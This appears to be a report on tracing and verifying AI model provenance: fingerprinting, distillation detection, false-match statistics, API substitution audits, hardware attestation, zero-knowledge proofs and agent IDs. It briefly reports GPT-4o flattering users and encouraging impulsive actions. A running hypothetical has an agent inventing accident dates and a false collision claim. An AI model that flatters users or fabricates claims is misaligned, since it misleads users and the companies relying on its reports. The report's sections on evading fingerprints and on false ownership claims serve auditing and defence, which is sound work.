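In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) estimate the chance of a false accusation more directly. They train one set of models on a teacher's reasoning and another only on reference answers, then check which set the suspect model resembles. In a preliminary experiment with one teacher, they detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. An investigator would have to train new sets of models for each teacher.

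A developer that expects copying can instead mark its model's output. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adjust the teacher's choice of words so that a student trained on its output picks up a detectable bias. They use a stand-in model to predict which words will have the most effect. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the teacher's reasoning but keep its answers correct, and report almost no false alarms when checking students for the mark. Neither method helps with answers the teacher gave before its developer started marking them. Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that later training can weaken or remove such marks.

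### Is a distilled model a descendant?

Researchers disagree about whether a model distilled from another (a "student" trained on a "teacher's" outputs) counts as derived from it, and their definitions affect their results. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, counts a student as derived from its teacher if the distillation was unauthorised. Zhang and colleagues count it as a descendant of the model whose weights it started from. They therefore place a version of Mistral-7B distilled from a Qwen-based DeepSeek model in the Mistral family. A test that linked this version to its teacher would be right under the first definition but wrong under the second.

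There are good reasons not to treat a teacher as a parent. The teacher's developer supplied no weights and may not know that the student exists. The teacher's influence can also be very small. The web contains a lot of AI-written text, so if 32 examples can leave a detectable trace, a rule that counted any training on a model's answers as descent would make most new models descendants of the popular ones. Text can also pass through several models before it reaches the student. If one model writes the answers and another rewrites them, Rawat and colleagues do not know which one their method would name.

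Leaving the teacher out altogether would cause problems for a recall, though. If Alder-Claims invented accident dates and another company trained its own model on those answers, the new model might learn to invent dates too. The insurer would need to warn that company, even though the two models shared no weights. The practical answer is to keep one entry for the model that supplied the weights and another for any model that supplied a substantial part of the training answers. Investigators could then trace a fault through either the weights or the answers.

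## How often would a fingerprint point to the wrong model or miss the right one?

A fingerprint test that falsely matched one unrelated model in 10,000 would work well for checking a single suspect model but would be nearly useless for searching a register of 2 million.

Suppose the laboratory already suspects claims-mini, perhaps because its download page copies a sentence from Alder-8B's. The test detects 95 per cent of true descendants and wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 other models. A match is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,500 times as likely if claims-mini descends from Alder-8B as if it doesn't. If the laboratory had put the probability of descent at 50 per cent before the test, a match would raise it to 99.99 per cent.

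Now suppose an investigator has only a file from the repair chain's server and compares it with all 2 million models, one of which is its source:

- expected false matches: 2,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 200
- expected true matches: 0.95
- chance that any one match is right: 0.95 ÷ 200.95 ≈ 0.5 per cent

The test is as accurate as before, but the investigator had no reason to suspect one model more than another. One search in 20 would also miss the source and return only false matches.

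Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect on a small scale. When they used their next-token test to search a few dozen candidate parents or fewer, 90 to 95 per cent of the links it reported were correct. When they named one suspected parent in advance, close to 100 per cent of the reported links were correct.

To keep the expected number of false matches in the large register to 0.01, the test would need a false match rate of 0.01 ÷ 2,000,000, or five in a billion. Researchers who design registers for media files make the same calculation. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) calculates that a register of ten million files needs an average false match rate of one in a billion for a 1 per cent chance of a false match per search. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), which covers marks hidden in images, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of registered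 keys. To reach such low rates, the investigator has to set a stricter cut-off and will usually miss more true matches.

A register could reduce false matches by storing fewer fingerprints. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), a study of image generators, recommends one for each base model at each image resolution. If the 2 million models came from 2,000 separately trained ones, the original test would produce 0.2 false matches per search instead of 200. The investigator would learn that the file belonged to the Alder-8B family, but would need other evidence to distinguish Alder-Claims from its relatives. The study also found that its method usually traced lightly modified generators to their base model but rarely traced heavily fine-tuned ones.

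### Whether published tests can support such rates

If a test makes no false matches in *n* independent comparisons of unrelated models, we can be 95 per cent confident that its false match rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 comparisons without a false match, and showing that it is below five in a billion takes about 600 million.

Published evaluations are much smaller. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LeaFBench, the largest public benchmark for comparing methods, built from seven base models and their descendants. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tests a method called BReF on a smaller collection.

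| Evaluation | Unrelated pairs | Lowest false match rate that a perfect score could support |
|---|---|---|
| Independence tests (Zhu and colleagues) | 141 | About 1 in 47 |
| BReF (Zeng and colleagues) | 337 | About 1 in 110 |
| TrFP (Tang and colleagues) | 672 | About 1 in 220 |
| LeaFBench (Shao and colleagues) | Fewer than 1,937 | About 1 in 650 at best |

Even these figures are too optimistic, because the pairs aren't independent. A researcher learns little more from comparing Alder-8B with 20 versions of Qwen than from comparing it with one. Researchers would need about 35,000 separately trained models to get 600 million pairs without reusing families.

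Zeng and colleagues report a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.0000 to 1.0000 for how well BReF separates true parents from models of other families. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling their own results, which contained no errors, so no resample could contain one either. The interval therefore gives no information about rare false matches. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on only 29 pairs and acknowledges that false matches in large registers need more study.

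Some researchers extrapolate instead. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), which marks models that control robots, fits curves to the scores of 1,024 wrong keys. At the cut-off where the observed error rate was 1 in 1,000, the curves closely matched it, giving 0.94 and 1.1 in 1,000. But a rate of five in a billion is 200,000 times lower, and the paper labels its lower rates as estimates from the fitted curve.

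Another approach is to calculate the error rate from theory. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, do this with a method called MDIR. It takes the lists of *d* numbers that each model uses to represent words and measures how well the two models' lists line up. For independent models and one fixed ordering of the numbers, the chance of a score of *t* or more is about exp(−*t*²/2). MDIR searches all possible orderings, so it multiplies that chance by the number of orderings, *d*!:

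p ≈ d! × exp(−t²/2)

If *d* is 4,096, the number of orderings is about e²⁹⁹⁷⁹, and a perfect match would score 4,096. A score of 244 is then no evidence, but a score of 260 gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶⁵⁰, which would easily remain significant after correcting for a search of 2 million models.

The calculation assumes that independently trained models line up no better than chance. Zhang and Goldstein justify this for some training methods under idealised conditions, but say that AdamW, a common method, is harder to analyse. The exact p-values of Zhu and colleagues also depend on assumptions about training.

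A p-value also accounts only for coincidence, not for the chance that an examiner tested the wrong file or that a developer published a model under the wrong description, as Kuditipudi and colleagues suspect happened with one of the Pythia models. Such mistakes are almost certainly more common than five in a billion.

### How the methods compare

LeaFBench counts 149 "instances" because it includes the same models running with different instructions, sampling settings or retrieved documents. The table gives results from three teams. Ranking scores and detection rates mean the same as in the Stemma results, with detection rates measured at a false match rate of 1 per cent.

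| Method | What the examiner needs | Ranking score | Detection rate | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDIR | Weights | 1.000 | 100% | Zhang and Goldstein |
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% | Shao and colleagues |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% | Shao and colleagues |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| SetPrint | Answers | 0.776 | 40.3% | Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint* |
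| ZeroPrint | Answers | 0.721 | 32.0% | Han and colleagues |
| TRAP | Answers | 0.712 | 22.7% | Shao and colleagues |
| MET | Answers | 0.654 | 35.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 25.3% | Shao and colleagues |

Access to the weights makes by far the largest difference. If an inspector checked 1,000 contractors' models, 50 of which were disguised versions of one Chinese model, SetPrint would find about 20 of the 50 and falsely match about 10 of the other 950. PDF, which uses the weights, would find nearly all 50, also with about 10 false matches. If the inspector compared every model with 25 Chinese families instead of one, an unrelated model would have a 22 per cent chance of matching at least one, assuming the errors were independent, and about 210 contractors would be falsely suspected.

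HonestAGI used the PDF measure to accuse Huawei of deriving its Pangu model from Qwen. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), the paper behind the accusation, argues that a correlation of 0.927 far exceeds the usual similarity between models. PDF's results on LeaFBench make it somewhat harder to dismiss the correlation as a trend that many models share. But LeaFBench doesn't cover the kind of modification that HonestAGI alleged, expanding a model into a larger one.

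The scores behind these averages vary widely between models. LLMmap's ranking score was 0.810 when the source was the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, but only 0.257, much worse than guessing, when it was the base model. Shao and colleagues think chat models are easier to recognise because they answer more consistently. Fine-tuning reduced MET's score to 0.505, which means MET could hardly recognise fine-tuned models.

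The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. Zeng and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a model's documented parent first among up to 19 candidates. REEF succeeded for 15 of 22 models, MET for 14, ZeroPrint for 7 and LLMmap for 5. ZeroPrint does better than MET on LeaFBench's ranking score, but here it identified half as many parents. Simply counting shared answers to multiple-choice questions did as well as MET.

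The researchers' own method, BReF, found all 22 parent models, but it needs the model's probabilities for four answer options, which many services don't provide. The perfect score also depended on using 25 selected questions. BReF found 19 parents with 100 questions, and between 18 and 20 when the researchers rearranged the answer options.

Implanted fingerprints produce a different balance of false matches and misses. If Chain & Hash works as designed, searching even a register of 2 million models would produce almost no chance matches. But when Xu and Sheng tried it on 48 modified models, only 58.3 per cent of the secret replies survived on average, compared with 52.1 per cent for Instructional Fingerprinting. Searching such a register would also be slow, because an investigator would have to ask the suspect model up to 20 million secret questions, ten for each model in the register.

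### Why unrelated models can look alike

Many developers build models to similar designs, so the models' weights form tables of the same shape and may follow similar trends from layer to layer. Models with the same tokenizer choose each next piece of text from the same list. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same public text, and increasingly from one another's answers.

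False matches are more likely between models specialised for the same task. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two independent models for medical diagnosis, which may agree because medicine limits the sensible answers. Similarly, Alder-Claims would probably resemble other companies' claims models more than it resembled a poetry generator. An average false match rate of 1 in 10,000 could hide a much higher rate among insurance models, which are the models an investigator would most want to tell apart.

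Asking more questions reduces errors due to chance, but not errors caused by a poor choice of control models. Nikolić and colleagues can set a limit only on the errors due to chance.

Shared traits are better evidence that two models are related when the traits are unusual. Zhang and Goldstein describe how questions about oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, helped to link a model called Llama3-V to MiniCPM, an earlier model that a student group at Stanford had reportedly copied. Few models would learn to read those inscriptions independently, while unrelated models often give the same answer to common questions, such as what the capital of France is.

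### Evasion and false claims

Error rates measured on ordinary models may not apply when someone is trying to fool the test. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the person who modified the model doesn't know how the test works. Shao and colleagues review studies in which attackers defeated many existing methods, sometimes with little damage to the model's usefulness. They consider this research immature and say existing attacks tend to be either slow or unreliable.

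A dishonest accuser can also produce a false match on purpose. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made successful ownership claims against models unrelated to the accuser's. Their attacks always worked against schemes that followed the general procedure they studied. Their targets included Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) found three more fingerprinting tests vulnerable to false claims and proposed a method designed to resist them.

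One defence is to require claimants to deposit a hash of their test with a neutral party before any dispute, as Chain & Hash does. A trusted timestamp on the deposit would show that the claimant hadn't rewritten the questions after seeing the suspect model.

Registration alone isn't enough, because the false claims in *FIT-Print* used registered tests. The neutral party should also run each test on unrelated models that the claimant didn't choose. If those models also match, the test is worthless as evidence.

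Using several methods together makes both evasion and false claims harder, but the gain depends on how different the methods are. If two tests each falsely match 1 per cent of unrelated models and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same model only once in 10,000 cases. If the second test also falsely matches half the models that the first does, both will be wrong once in 200 cases. Two tests based on the same public exam questions could easily share errors in this way, while a test of weights and a secret question would probably share fewer.

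### Marks that are hard to remove

Developers would have a stronger defence if removing a mark always damaged the model, and *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) proves a limited version of this. Its method makes small changes to numbers in the model's last layer, which make some words slightly more likely. The developer can look for those changes in the weights or for their effects in the model's text. The proof shows that anyone who alters the model enough to remove the mark will no longer get high-quality text from it.

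The result depends on treating the original, unmarked model as the standard of ideal quality. It also does not cover anyone who knows enough to train a good unmarked model of their own. This limit is unavoidable because nothing would put the mark into a model trained from scratch.

*LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2025) bases its guarantee against removal on the difficulty of estimating an average with few non-zero entries from data that someone has partly corrupted. Any program that removed the watermark would indirectly have to solve this problem. Researchers believe that no fast solution exists, but the guarantee would fail if somebody found one.

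*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested existing marks for open models and concluded that none was truly durable. The proofs can still be correct, because they apply only under their assumptions. For example, the insurer wants Alder-Claims to write like a claims handler rather than like Alder-8B, so it may want a change that counts as a loss of quality in the first proof.

Tests based only on models' answers also could not tell a derived model from an independent one if the two always gave the same answers.

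### What a match could support

A match based on answers alone is enough to open an inquiry. At SetPrint's rates, it multiplies the odds that one model descends from the other by about 40, and asking a company where its model came from takes little effort. *LiteGuard* (2026), which proposes another fingerprinting method, recommends treating a match as preliminary evidence.

Questions about a model's origin should probably be raised privately at first. *AttnDiff* (2026) warns that wrong attributions could lead to legal accusations against honest open-source developers and discourage them from collaborating. HonestAGI publicly accused Huawei, but its analysis was later deleted from GitHub, according to The Decoder, and the dispute was left unresolved.

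If the weights of two named models match strongly, the company under suspicion could reasonably be expected to explain why. The examiner should first report how suitable unrelated models score and confirm the result with a different kind of test. The company could then respond by, for instance, showing training logs and early copies of the model to an independent expert, which would be fairly easy for an honest company that had kept them. The evidence about Pangu seems strong enough to justify asking Huawei for these records, though it doesn't establish that Huawei copied Qwen.

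A fingerprint alone should not be enough to find someone at fault. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating BReF's score by itself as proof of lineage or legal ownership. Even conclusive proof of descent from Alder-8B would not show wrongdoing, because the laboratory released that model for others to use. A court would also need the licence terms, the dates and evidence of who made the changes.

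For the false collision claim, a match would show whose weights the repair chain's agent was built on, but not why it invented a collision. The investigator would also need to confirm that the model the examiner tested was the one running when the agent filed the claim.

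## How can an outsider check which model a service is running?

Suppose the repair chain stops running claims-mini on its own server and rents Alder-8B from a hosting company instead. Its agent requests "alder-8b" by name and gets text back, but the hosting company can attach that name to any model. Comparing the service's answers with the real model's takes little effort and usually exposes a complete swap, but it can miss a company that sends only some requests to a different model. Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs give stronger evidence, if the company agrees to provide it.

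### One name, several models

Providers often keep a name and change the model behind it. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records what customers received when they asked for deepseek-v4-flash:

| From | Model that answered |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2026 | A preview version of V4-Flash |
| 31 July 2026 | V4-Flash-0731, with the same design and size but new later-stage training |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture |

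An older model name, deepseek-chat, referred to eleven models in turn between May 2024 and April 2026. In September DeepSeek (2026) said it would soon answer all requests for its flagship V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash, but it dropped the plan after customers asked to keep V4-Pro.

Other companies selling the same models made different choices. Tencent Cloud gave the new release a separate name because its capability and performance differed considerably from the old version's. The cloud platform CloudBase (2026) also used a separate name, but warned that it would automatically switch customers who hadn't moved by 27 September.

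A dated name is safer, because Anthropic states that models with the same date in their names are identical on every platform and do not change. Its shorter names are harder to interpret, because Anthropic changed its naming system with the 4.6 generation. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that moves to the newest dated version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 refers permanently to one version. Customers can look up which version an alias currently refers to, using the function described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*. An investigator would need the answer from the day of the incident and would have to trust Anthropic that it was correct.

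OpenAI's GPT-4o changed several times in a few days in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version that turned out to flatter them, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. Someone who used GPT-4o throughout this period could therefore have used the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with different instructions, and then the old weights again.

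About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the GPT‑4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce subtle changes too.

Some services choose a model separately for each request. Anthropic runs automatic safety checks on requests to Claude Fable 5.2 and may pass a flagged request to a less capable Opus model. It intends to show users when this happens. Opus 5 and 5.5 have similar checks, which also cover files and search results. A document can therefore trigger the switch even if the user typed nothing unusual (Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*).

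Professional testers of the earlier Fable 5 could not readily tell which model they were getting, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On one programming test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now logs both the model a tester requested and the one that answered, but only if the provider reports the switch.

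Faults can also change a service's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

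Anthropic's own quality tests missed the problems users were reporting. A hash of the weights wouldn't have revealed them either, because the faults were in the software and settings around the model.

### How many questions an audit needs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an auditor has to compare how often a service gives each answer. Suppose the real Alder-8B answers "yes" to a certain question 60 per cent of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 40 per cent of the time. The auditor asks the service 200 times. The standard error, which measures the usual size of chance variation, is

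√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The real model should output "yes" about 120 times and the substitute about 80 times. That gap of 20 percentage points is nearly six standard errors, so a complete swap would be obvious.

If the hosting company diverts only a fifth of requests, the expected rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 per cent. With 200 queries, a shift of 4 points is barely more than one standard error and could easily be chance. For the shift to equal three standard errors, the auditor needs

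0.6 × 0.4 × (3 ÷ 0.04)² = 1,350 queries

| Share of requests diverted | Expected "yes" rate | Queries for three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 54 |
| 20% | 56% | 1,350 |
| 10% | 58% | 5,400 |
| 5% | 59% | 21,600 |

Halving the share of diverted requests quadruples the number of queries needed. Even with these numbers of queries, the auditor will miss the diversion about half the time, because the observed shift will fall short of three standard errors. The auditor also has to run the real model many times to know the 60 per cent figure accurately.

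### Audits of services that offer open models

Longer answers contain more information than a "yes" or "no". In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent each of 20 to 25 prompts about ten times to both a service and a trusted copy of the model. They compared pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token. If the service runs the real model, its answers should resemble the trusted copy's as closely as the trusted copy's answers resemble one another.

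In simulations, this test detected a median of 77.4 per cent of changes such as quantization and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then used it to audit 31 endpoints, each a provider's offering of one of four Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had released, and some were further from Meta's model than a completely different model would have been.

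A customer who paid for the full-precision model wants these audits to detect quantization, whereas a fingerprint that traces descent should still match after it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites evidence that fingerprinting methods miss quantized substitutes. Its method ranks each answer from the service among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, every rank should be equally likely.

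A mismatch doesn't have to mean dishonesty. Providers choose how random the answers should be, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own instructions, often without documenting any of this. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for such choices:

1. The auditor sends the service 200 prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs the promised model on those answers and measures how surprising each one is, compared with what that model would typically write.
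3. The auditor adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the average score is about zero. This removes differences that affect all the answers.
4. The auditor counts answers that still score above 3, meaning three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The service fails if there are more of them than the real model produces under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

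An auditor who counts unlikely answers individually can use far fewer queries than the "yes" or "no" test needs. If the company diverts a tenth of 200 requests to a substitute model, the substitute's 20 or so answers hardly change an average, but a few of them may contain wording that Alder-8B would almost never produce.

The researchers tried the method on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, all serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. They then simulated cheating by mixing in answers from other models. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the method detected the cheating at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest configurations, detected nothing in the main comparisons. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

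*API-TAIL* almost always missed one substitute, the previous version of Qwen running on its developer's own platform with default settings. The detection rate was zero when this substitute answered a tenth of requests and 7 per cent when it answered a quarter. When another company served the same old version, the rate at a tenth was 69 per cent. The researchers relied on providers' documentation and a short test to judge which endpoints were honest, so the 26 could have included one that was secretly substituting another model.

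A provider that recognised an auditor's prompts could answer them with the model it advertises and use a different one for customers. Auditors should therefore send prompts that look like ordinary customers' requests. They also need to repeat the tests regularly, because an audit in October wouldn't show which model the service was using in July.

### Unofficial resellers

These tests need a trusted source of the model's answers, and most of them need the weights. For closed models, an outsider can compare a reseller with the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. The paper identifies 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers.

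The team tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three popular resellers. They used LLMmap, which matches a service's answers to the closest model in a reference collection. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one poorly. The "GPT-5" offered by two resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

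LLMmap did poorly on LeaFBench, so its results call for caution. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six endpoints they had built themselves, where it wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3 per cent of the time and missed substituted models 5 per cent of the time. At a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 genuine endpoints, far fewer than the eleven it flagged.

However, four of the eleven mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. A reseller trying to save money is unlikely to do that. Some of these mismatches may be LLMmap errors, or the reseller may have replaced an old model. The evidence for cheating is stronger where a small open model seems to have replaced an expensive one.

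A fingerprint match didn't guarantee the right behaviour either. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 per cent on a set of medical exam questions through the official service, but about 37 per cent through all three resellers. LLMmap identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three. The researchers couldn't establish the cause, though hidden instructions or restrictive settings might explain the gap.

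An outsider who finds a mismatch may not be able to identify anyone to hold responsible. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the services have since closed.

### Why identical weights can give different answers

An outsider can run the same weights on the same request and compare the answers, but these often differ even when the provider is honest. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 both times and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

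A model's calculations involve billions of such additions. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and both the batch size and the type of chip can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. Reusing stored calculations from earlier requests can also make answers diverge, and quantization amplifies this, according to the title of *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026).

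One of Anthropic's faults came from rounding. Some parts of the software used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they sometimes ranked different words as most probable, and the software dropped the best word. A workaround hid the problem until August 2025, when Anthropic removed the workaround and exposed a deeper fault. The results then varied with unrelated details, including whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

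Engineers can make a server repeat its answers exactly by fixing the order of the calculations. But *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two systems can each be repeatable and still give different answers from each other. A verifier therefore needs to know how much difference between systems is normal.

In *VeriLLM* (2025), verifiers recalculate the model's internal values and check how far the service's values differ from theirs. They compare these differences with those from honest runs at full precision. Ordinary rounding produces differences within the limits, while 8-bit quantization shifts the values in a consistent way.

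*DiFR* (2025) instead removes the deliberate randomness by having the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, a number that determines all the random choices. They should then pick the same word nearly every time. The method distinguished 4-bit quantization from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. If the provider also sent compressed versions of the model's internal numbers, two tokens were enough. However, the verifier needs the weights, and the provider has to cooperate on the seed.

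### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they have loaded. They run that software in a protected area of memory that the server's owner can't read or alter. For the repair chain, this could work as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes what customers need to check its signatures.
2. When the hosting company's server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads into protected memory.
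3. That software hashes the weights file before loading it and adds the result to the report.
4. The repair chain sends a random number. The chip signs it together with the hashes, so the hosting company can't reuse an old report.
5. The repair chain checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones for the serving software and Alder-8B.
6. It encrypts its requests with a key that only the software in protected memory can use, so the hosting company can't quietly send them to another server.

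The third step is easy to overlook. If the serving software accepts any weights file, its own hash gives no information about the model.

On the NVIDIA systems in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the main processor and the graphics processor each produce a report, and the graphics processor releases its keys only after both reports pass verification. The protection also covers the connections between graphics processors, which the largest models need because they don't fit on one.

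The slowdown from attestation is already small enough for commercial use. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chip, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data in and out of protected memory. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that once a model was running in protected mode, adding attestation did not slow it further. Hosts that frequently swap models may lose more, since *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study in which swapping took longer in protected mode.

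Checking a model through signed hardware reports still requires trusting the chip makers and trusting that nobody has extracted a signing key. Somebody also has to inspect the serving software, which could add hidden instructions to every request. Software containing Anthropic's rounding fault would still have produced a valid report. With a closed model, the customer can't compute the hash independently, so a match shows only that the service is running the file named by the developer or an auditor.

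### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights or relying on a special chip. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the basic arrangement:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights, much as a hash does.
2. It runs the model on the customer's request.
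3. It computes a proof that the committed weights produce this answer from this request.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment and the answer.

This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. If someone claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, a checker can multiply both the original tables and the claimed result by a random list of numbers and see whether the answers match, without repeating the full multiplication. A wrong result will almost never pass. Proof systems use related tricks and add cryptography to hide the weights.

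In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider commits to the numbers passed from each layer to the next, then proves each layer's computation separately, so several machines can share the work. The customer checks that each layer's input matches the previous layer's output, and that the commitment to the weights matches the model the provider announced. Each layer's proof is only a few kilobytes.

Producing the proofs is still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model slightly smaller than Alder-8B, and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. At that speed, proving the answers to a 200-question audit would take almost 22 hours. The framework with the published commitment aims to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, with proofs that stay the same size however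 large the model is, but the provider still has to do the work of producing them.

Checking only part of the calculation takes less computing. In the lightweight protocol, the service commits to all the model's intermediate numbers, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along one path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. But the customer receives around 3.4 megabytes of data, including some of the weights, and a single check could miss a change that affected only a small part of the model.

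Even a full proof covers only the calculation the provider agreed to prove. It won't reveal hidden instructions unless it covers all of the model's input. If the provider chooses the random seed, it can run the model repeatedly and prove only the answer it prefers.

### Why neither proof shows descent

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs both connect a service to one exact set of weights. If the hosting company served claims-mini, an attestation report would contain that model's hash. The repair chain would still need a signed lineage record or a comparison of the weights to connect the model with Alder-8B.

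Proofs of training instead concern how somebody produced the weights. In principle, the insurer could use one to show, without publishing its customers' letters, that it had made Alder-Claims from Alder-8B. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for a 512-token test on a model with 13 billion weights, excluding the time needed to commit to the weights. Like a signed lineage record, such a proof helps only if the modifier chooses to produce it.

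Any attestation report or proof also goes to the hosting company's customer, the repair chain. The company that received the false collision claim could check which model helped write it only if the repair chain's agent sent the report or proof along with the form.

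## How can a running agent carry an identifier that others can check?

An agent can send an identifier with each request. The recipient can check the identifier if someone the recipient trusts has signed it and tied it to the agent's messages. Most current designs identify the agent's program, its operator or whoever holds a secret key, so the identifier can stay valid after somebody replaces the model.

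### An ID for each instance

Chan and colleagues propose giving every instance its own ID. This consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are facts attached to that string. Suppose the company that hosts Alder-8B for the repair chain issues such IDs. The chain's agent might send this one with a claim:

| Part of the ID | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | alder-8b:7f3a91 (the system, then the instance) |
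| System card | A link to a description of the system, its tests and its limitations |
| Incident record | A link to known incidents involving the system |
| Ancestor | The ID of the agent that started this one |
| Descendants | The IDs of two agents that this one has started |

Services already give programs API tokens, which work much like passwords. A service can block a misbehaving agent by cancelling its token, but the token doesn't identify the agent anywhere else. With an instance ID, several services could report the same agent to the organisation that runs it (its deployer), which could then shut it down.

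The links between agents are meant for cases where one agent starts many others. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent sets up sub-agents at several companies to make scam phone calls. Police could follow the links from any of the calls back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might manage this anyway by tracing IP addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose deployers that don't issue IDs, unless telephone companies refused to connect agents without one.

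Chan and colleagues would introduce IDs first for services where agents can do a lot of damage, such as those that handle large payments or contact with strangers. They suggest that services limit how fast agents without IDs can send requests, rather than block them.

### Altered, forged and borrowed IDs

| Attack | How it might work | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Someone intercepts the agent's ID on its way to the recipient and removes an incident | Send the ID over TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, which detects changes |
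| A forged ID | A fraudster makes up an ID and claims that the hosting company issued it | The hosting company signs its IDs, and a trusted third party confirms which public key belongs to it |
| A genuine ID on another instance | A fraudster copies the ID of the repair chain's agent and attaches it to their own agent's claim | The hosting company signs the ID together with the agent's output |

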